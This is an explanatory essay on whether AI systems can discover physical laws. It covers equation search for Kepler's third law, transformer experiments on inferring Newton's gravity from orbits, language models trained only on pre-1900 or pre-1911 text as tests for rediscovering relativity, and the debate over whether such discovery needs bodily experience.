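Johannes Kepler came close to passing this test in the early seventeenth century. He found his laws of planetary motion mainly by studying the astronomer Tycho Brahe's recorded measurements. Kepler could also see the sky, but he would have learned little about the shape of Mars's orbit just by looking up.

One of Kepler's laws relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. A computer can find this law by searching for equations. BACON, an early program of this kind, used simple rules. If two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other, and if one rose while the other fell, it multiplied them. In the table, the distance *D* is in multiples of the Earth's distance and the period *P* is in years.

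| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program divides *D* by *P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies those two. The result, *D*³/*P*², is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

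*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent successes in equation search. AI Feynman recovered equations that appear in Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Another program produced a new candidate formula for estimating dark matter's concentration from the mass of nearby cosmic structures, so equation search isn't limited to laws people have already written down.

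But these programs depend on someone choosing suitable columns. Tycho recorded the directions in which the planets appeared from Earth, not their distances from the Sun. To get the distances, Kepler had to suppose that the Earth was moving and work out its path. A program given *D* and *P* starts with the results of this work.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer could infer Newton's law of gravity from planets' positions without being told which quantities mattered. They simulated ten million solar systems of up to ten planets each, encoded the positions as 20 billion tokens, and trained a model with 109 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths) to predict the next token. The training data contained no physics text from which the model could have copied the law.

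It predicted positions very well, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than you would get by assuming each planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about a thousand times smaller.

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers gave it new tasks with few examples. Many rules will fit a few examples, so the rule a model learns from them shows which assumptions it tends to apply. A physicist who knew the force on a planet at a few points would assume that it depended on mass and distance, and would work out the force at other points on that basis.

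The researchers first made 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. If the model had organised its knowledge around these quantities, the copies would have given similar answers for similar situations. Instead, they often gave different answers for nearly identical situations and similar answers for very different ones.

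They then trained the model on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Finally, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used an equation-search program to find a formula for its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions, and none was Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of *m*₁, which doesn't depend on distance.

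For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple program, which predicted each force from the two most similar examples. The equation search recovered Newton's law from the program's predictions in all five samples.

#### How much the failure shows

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, just as a stone's mass has no effect on how fast it falls, so nobody could work out the size of the force from the positions alone. To make the comparison fairer, Vafa and colleagues gave the model two true force values from each test system, so that it only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search still didn't find Newton's law.

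An equation-search program returns the best formula it can build from the functions it is given, even if the numbers it is fitting are mostly error, so a cosine in a formula doesn't mean that the model was calculating cosines. The five formulas are better evidence that the model's predictions followed no simple law than that the model had learned five wrong laws.

The training data also did little to make the model learn about forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moved in an ellipse, as Kepler had described. A model that had learned Kepler's laws could have predicted every position without representing force. Newton's law is more useful than Kepler's laws because it also covers falling stones, tides and the way planets disturb each other's orbits, but the data included none of these.

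A similar experiment with the board game Othello supports this explanation. When researchers trained a model of Othello moves to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The model had apparently learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict moves.

Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, language models trained on text that covered Newton's law. For each of five simulated systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, labelled only "outcome". It had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small and the models are old by 2026, but the result suggests that a model able to state a law can still fail to recognise it in a column of numbers.

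### Changing what the model assumes

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure and found that three changes to the model's design were enough to reverse it.

They started with the tokens that Vafa and colleagues had used for coordinates. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 intervals, and each interval had its own token. An untrained network has no information about which intervals are close together, so it has to learn this. A linear probe recovered only a rough map of the intervals from the trained model, with an R² of 0.86, and on this map a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. The model's predictions were so accurate that it may have had a better map in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

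Liu and colleagues gave their own model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it did not have to learn a map. But small errors then built up from one prediction to the next, until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the model learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs.

The model then predicted orbits better than versions that used tokens, but it did so by fitting ellipses. When it could use the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When it could use only the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

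Two positions make such a difference because of the form of Newton's laws. Over a short time step, approximately,

next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)².

Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line at a steady speed. That term is a second difference, like the 9.8 in the free-fall table. A model that has only two positions has too little of the orbit to fit an ellipse, so the natural way to predict the next position is to calculate the acceleration, which depends on the force.

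Earlier researchers had recovered the law of gravity from orbits with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built into it. Liu and colleagues built in much less, but they limited their model's memory to two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need only two. A longer memory predicted more accurately, so someone who had never heard of Newton and chose the model by accuracy alone would have kept it.

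Two positions were also enough only because every sun in Liu and colleagues' simulation pulled with the same strength. Vafa and colleagues used suns of different masses, so a learner would need at least a third position to tell how strongly a particular sun pulls. Liu and colleagues found the force in the network because they knew what to look for. The network didn't output a law, and they say a fully independent system would need another component to do this.

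The orbit experiments show that a learner's assumptions can matter as much as its data. Solomonoff induction would not require choosing a memory length, because it includes programs with every possible memory length. But it is not obvious that it would favor Newton's law if the data described only separate ellipses.

### Leaving Einstein out of the library

A library from before a discovery contains much more varied evidence than a list of orbits. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. That text would include observations of the unexplained movement of Mercury's orbit, which strongly favour general relativity once someone has thought of the theory.

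Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis is a similar project with an earlier cut-off. He trained GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then described experimental observations to it and asked what they meant. The model had some partial successes, but Hla doubts that it reasons.

Supplying the observations makes the task much easier, because someone who knows the answer can pick out the few that matter. People can sometimes do this without hindsight. In April 1900, the physicist Lord Kelvin gave a lecture about two "clouds" over physics, which turned out to be connected with relativity and quantum theory. But a model that needs a person to choose its puzzles has done less than Kelvin, let alone Einstein. Some evidence also came too late to be in the model's training text. Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that brighter light doesn't give more energy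 to each electron it knocks out of a metal, so GPT-1900 could learn this only from a prompt.

Partial successes are also hard to judge, because old books contain ideas that sound modern. A model's output that light consists of particles may come from Newton, and output that matter is curved space may come from William Clifford, who suggested this in the 1870s. It would be much more impressive if a model produced the law that the energy of each particle of light is proportional to its frequency, or derived a number that nobody had yet measured.

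Hla also used modern models, which have learned relativity and quantum theory, to help with the later stages of training. If they write examples or grade answers, they may steer the model being trained towards explanations consistent with those theories, even if nobody intends this. Comparing its answers before and after these stages would give some idea of how much the modern models contributed.

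#### What each cut-off can test

Two other historical models have later cut-offs. TypewriterLM learned from text up to 1913, and Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, learned from text written before 1931.

| Text ends | Model | Ideas already published | Ideas still to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | GPT-1900 | Electromagnetism, Mercury's unexplained movement | Quanta, special and general relativity |
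| 1911 | Hassabis's proposal | Quanta, special relativity, Einstein's first ideas about gravity | General relativity |
| 1913 | TypewriterLM | Possibly an early draft of general relativity | The final equations of general relativity, quantum mechanics |
| Before 1931 | Talkie | General relativity, quantum mechanics | The neutron, nuclear fission |

Training text with a 1911 cut-off can still include Einstein's crucial idea for general relativity, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. He had the idea in 1907 and published it soon afterwards in a review article, so a model trained on that article wouldn't have to produce the idea itself. By mid-1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had published a draft of the theory that contained most of its principles. They had also come very close to the right equations but rejected them by mistake. A model trained on the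 draft would mainly have to find that mistake. Einstein published in German, so whether these models were trained on such papers depends on what their builders collected.

The 1911 cut-off does offer a good way to detect copying. That year, Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds, whereas his finished theory of general relativity gives about 1.75. A model that was only copying his 1911 paper would give the smaller number, while one that had found general relativity could calculate the larger.

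Talkie can't be used to test whether a model could discover relativity or quantum mechanics, because its training text already describes them. It could be asked to predict the physics of the 1930s, but much of that came from new experiments. James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932 by studying radiation, and a reader in 1930 could at best have predicted it. Ernest Rutherford had suggested such a particle in 1920, so a model might copy even this prediction from its text. A later cut-off does allow more training text, so the model is more likely to be able to follow a long argument.

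#### How to detect a leak

Later knowledge can get into a historical library by accident. A catalogue may give the wrong date for a book, or a reprint from 1950 may keep the date of the 1890 original and add a modern introduction. Researchers can search for words that didn't exist at a text's stated date, such as "photon", which became the name for a particle of light in the 1920s. This search misses passages that explain a later idea in older words.

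Researchers can also test whether the trained model has information about events after the cut-off date of its training text. Suppose they write 200 pairs of sentences about such events. The two sentences in a pair differ in one unpredictable detail, such as whether an earthquake in 1923 destroyed much of Tokyo or of Osaka. If the details are equally plausible and the model has no later information, it should give the true sentence a higher probability in about 100 pairs, and by chance it would rarely do so in more than 114. If it does so in 140, later text has probably leaked into the training data.

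Another measure is the model's average loss, in bits per token, on newspapers from each year. The loss should rise after the cut-off, as papers increasingly mention people and events absent from the training text. If it hardly rises, the training text probably includes material from after the cut-off.

Both methods are better at finding large leaks than small ones. A single footnote about curved spacetime would hardly affect the model's results on newspapers but could ruin a test of whether it can discover general relativity. Researchers therefore also need to search the library for explanations of the theory they are testing the model's ability to discover.

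### Whether discovery takes a body

A month before Hassabis's proposal, his colleague Tom Zahavy argued that language models would fail such a test. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction is working out what follows from premises, induction is finding a general rule in many cases, and *abduction* is thinking of an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy says that language models have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but that their structure prevents them from making the abductive "jump" to new premises. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he accepts that they can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but denies that they can invent one that nobody has yet put into words.

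He thinks Einstein did this with very little data. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, just as Newton's theory required. The only known exception to the theory was Mercury, and astronomers blamed that on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce.

Einstein imagined someone falling off a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would feel as if he were standing on the Earth. Zahavy thinks Einstein drew on remembered bodily sensations, which a language model doesn't have. He suggests giving models realistic simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting the cable of an elevator. He concedes that a model given Einstein's premises could plausibly derive general relativity, including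 its prediction for Mercury.

#### The box on paper

The part about data is a fairly convincing argument against relying on data fitting alone. The part about sensation is weaker, because a reader can use school physics to work out what happens in the box.

Suppose the box accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second per second, far from any planet, and the physicist lets go of a stone. No force acts on the stone, so it keeps the speed it had while the floor catches up with it. To the physicist, the stone seems to fall at 9.8 metres per second per second, whatever its mass.

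On Earth, mass comes into the calculation twice. Gravity pulls on the stone in proportion to its gravitational mass *m*g, and the stone resists acceleration in proportion to its inertial mass *m*i. It therefore accelerates at

(*m*g / *m*i) × 9.8 metres per second per second.

All stones fall at the same rate only if their gravitational and inertial masses are equal. Experiments had shown that they are, but Newton's theory doesn't explain why. If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, the equality is no longer a coincidence, because a stone in an accelerating box appears to fall the same way whatever its mass.

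Books from before 1911 contain everything in this argument. Einstein had never stood in a box accelerating through empty space. Imagining one may have helped him notice the connection, but it didn't supply a missing physical fact. Zahavy could still be right that models without that kind of imagination are unlikely to notice the connection, but the reason would be that it is hard to find, not that their text lacks a fact they need.

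He anticipates a version of this reply, that Einstein was looking for a simpler theory that would cover both gravity and inertia. He answers that theories often look simple only afterwards. Einstein spent years on complicated and mistaken equations, and a system that preferred simplicity at each step might just have added a planet to Newton's theory. This is a good objection to a learner that improves one theory a little at a time, but not to Solomonoff induction, which considers every theory from the start.

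#### Planck and other routes

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample to Zahavy. In 1900, Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts of *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency of the radiation and *h* is a constant. Nobody has ever felt a quantum of energy, and Planck arrived at the idea through mathematics.

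They say that Planck had no data to compress and was responding to a contradiction, because classical physics predicted that a hot object would give off infinite energy. The claim that he had no data is doubtful. He was trying to account for new measurements of radiation, and Shalyt and colleagues class his early formula with Kepler's laws, as an equation that fitted data without an underlying principle to explain it. But on either account he didn't need to imagine a bodily experience, so the example still counts against Zahavy.

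Balani and Panda propose that a system can discover laws its text does not state only if being wrong has physical consequences for the system. They argue that a language model in use faces no such consequences, since its connections no longer change. But connections do change during training, when errors bring a penalty, so their argument doesn't show that a system that keeps learning would fail to discover such laws.

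They also describe two other replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and the quantum theory of fields. This shows that the elevator thought experiment isn't the only way to reach the theory. However, Feynman already knew the equations he was trying to derive, and the quantum theory he used didn't exist in 1911. Farmer agrees with Zahavy that most scientific abduction needs a body, but thinks recognising that two separately developed structures are the same is an exception. Einstein's idea that gravitational and inertial mass are one quantity may be an example.

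Shalyt and colleagues think AI lacks something else, the skill of asking the right questions and inventing principles to guide a new theory. They sort discoveries in physics roughly into new predictions or devices, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks. They found examples by AI of the first two kinds but none of the third. They attribute the recent emphasis on prediction to what people have chosen to build and reward, so AI may have produced no new frameworks partly because few people have tried to make it do so.

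#### Partial tests of the jump

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests a smaller part of Zahavy's claim. It gives 14 models 259 problems whose stated conditions rule out the most natural answer. Several models abandoned their usual answer and found a correct one, which is some evidence that models aren't limited to familiar answers. But the researchers supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to decide which conditions a theory of gravity should meet.

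*Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes training language models to visualise imagined events as part of their reasoning. If such a model solved problems that an otherwise identical model without pictures could not, this would support part of Zahavy's argument. Even then, the pictures might help by making a consequence easier to notice, as a diagram does for a mathematician.

### Too small, too little text, or no senses

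If a historical model fails to find relativity, the cause may be too little capacity, too little text, or a lack of senses. Each explanation implies that a different change would help.

| Explanation | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| Too little capacity | A larger model trained on the same text |
| Too little text | More text from before the cut-off |
| No senses | Images, video or measurements that contain no later physics |

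GPT-1900's results don't show which of these explanations is right, because the model is small, was trained on little text and has no senses. It was trained on 22 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 30 trillion that LeCun estimated in 2025 for a modern model. A useful comparison would be a model of the same size trained on the same amount of modern text. If that model also couldn't follow a multi-step argument about familiar physics, GPT-1900's failure would be very weak evidence about what nineteenth-century books contain.

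More text from before 1900 is hard to get because people published much less then than they do now. Researchers could instead remove relativity from a modern library, but they would have to remove far more than physics books, because explanations of satellite navigation, nuclear power and the age of the universe all contain clues to it.

The kind of text may matter as well as the amount. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied facts that a model sees exactly once in training. If a model reads 1,000 statements and 200 of them appear only once, a standard statistical estimate puts the chance that the next statement will be new at about 20%. A well-calibrated model should therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it hasn't seen. Some of those will be discoveries and others false. If half of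 the plausible new statements are true, the model should make about one false claim for every discovery.

To test this, the researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and changes to DNA with particular effects. They checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cut-offs. Models trained on more facts that each appeared only once made more discoveries, which suggests that many rare reports may be more useful than repeated copies of a few. But a new chemical formula is another case of a familiar kind, and the experiments don't show that such training would help a model find a new law of physics.

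Uzunoglu and colleagues also mention that leading models have contributed to a counterexample to a famous conjecture in algebra and to a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Both are discoveries in mathematics. The second is about what follows from equations physicists already had, so it is closer to the deduction that Zahavy grants than to finding a law.

The model's lack of senses is a poor explanation for the results of the orbit experiments. The model received the planets' positions more precisely than any eye could see them, and a video of the same orbits would have given it no more information about gravity. Liu and colleagues got a different result by changing the model's assumptions, without adding a new kind of input.

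The senses also provide little evidence for general relativity, since its effect on a dropped object is far too small to notice. The evidence came from telescopes and delicate balances, and most physicists in 1911 knew it from reading, as a text-only learner would.
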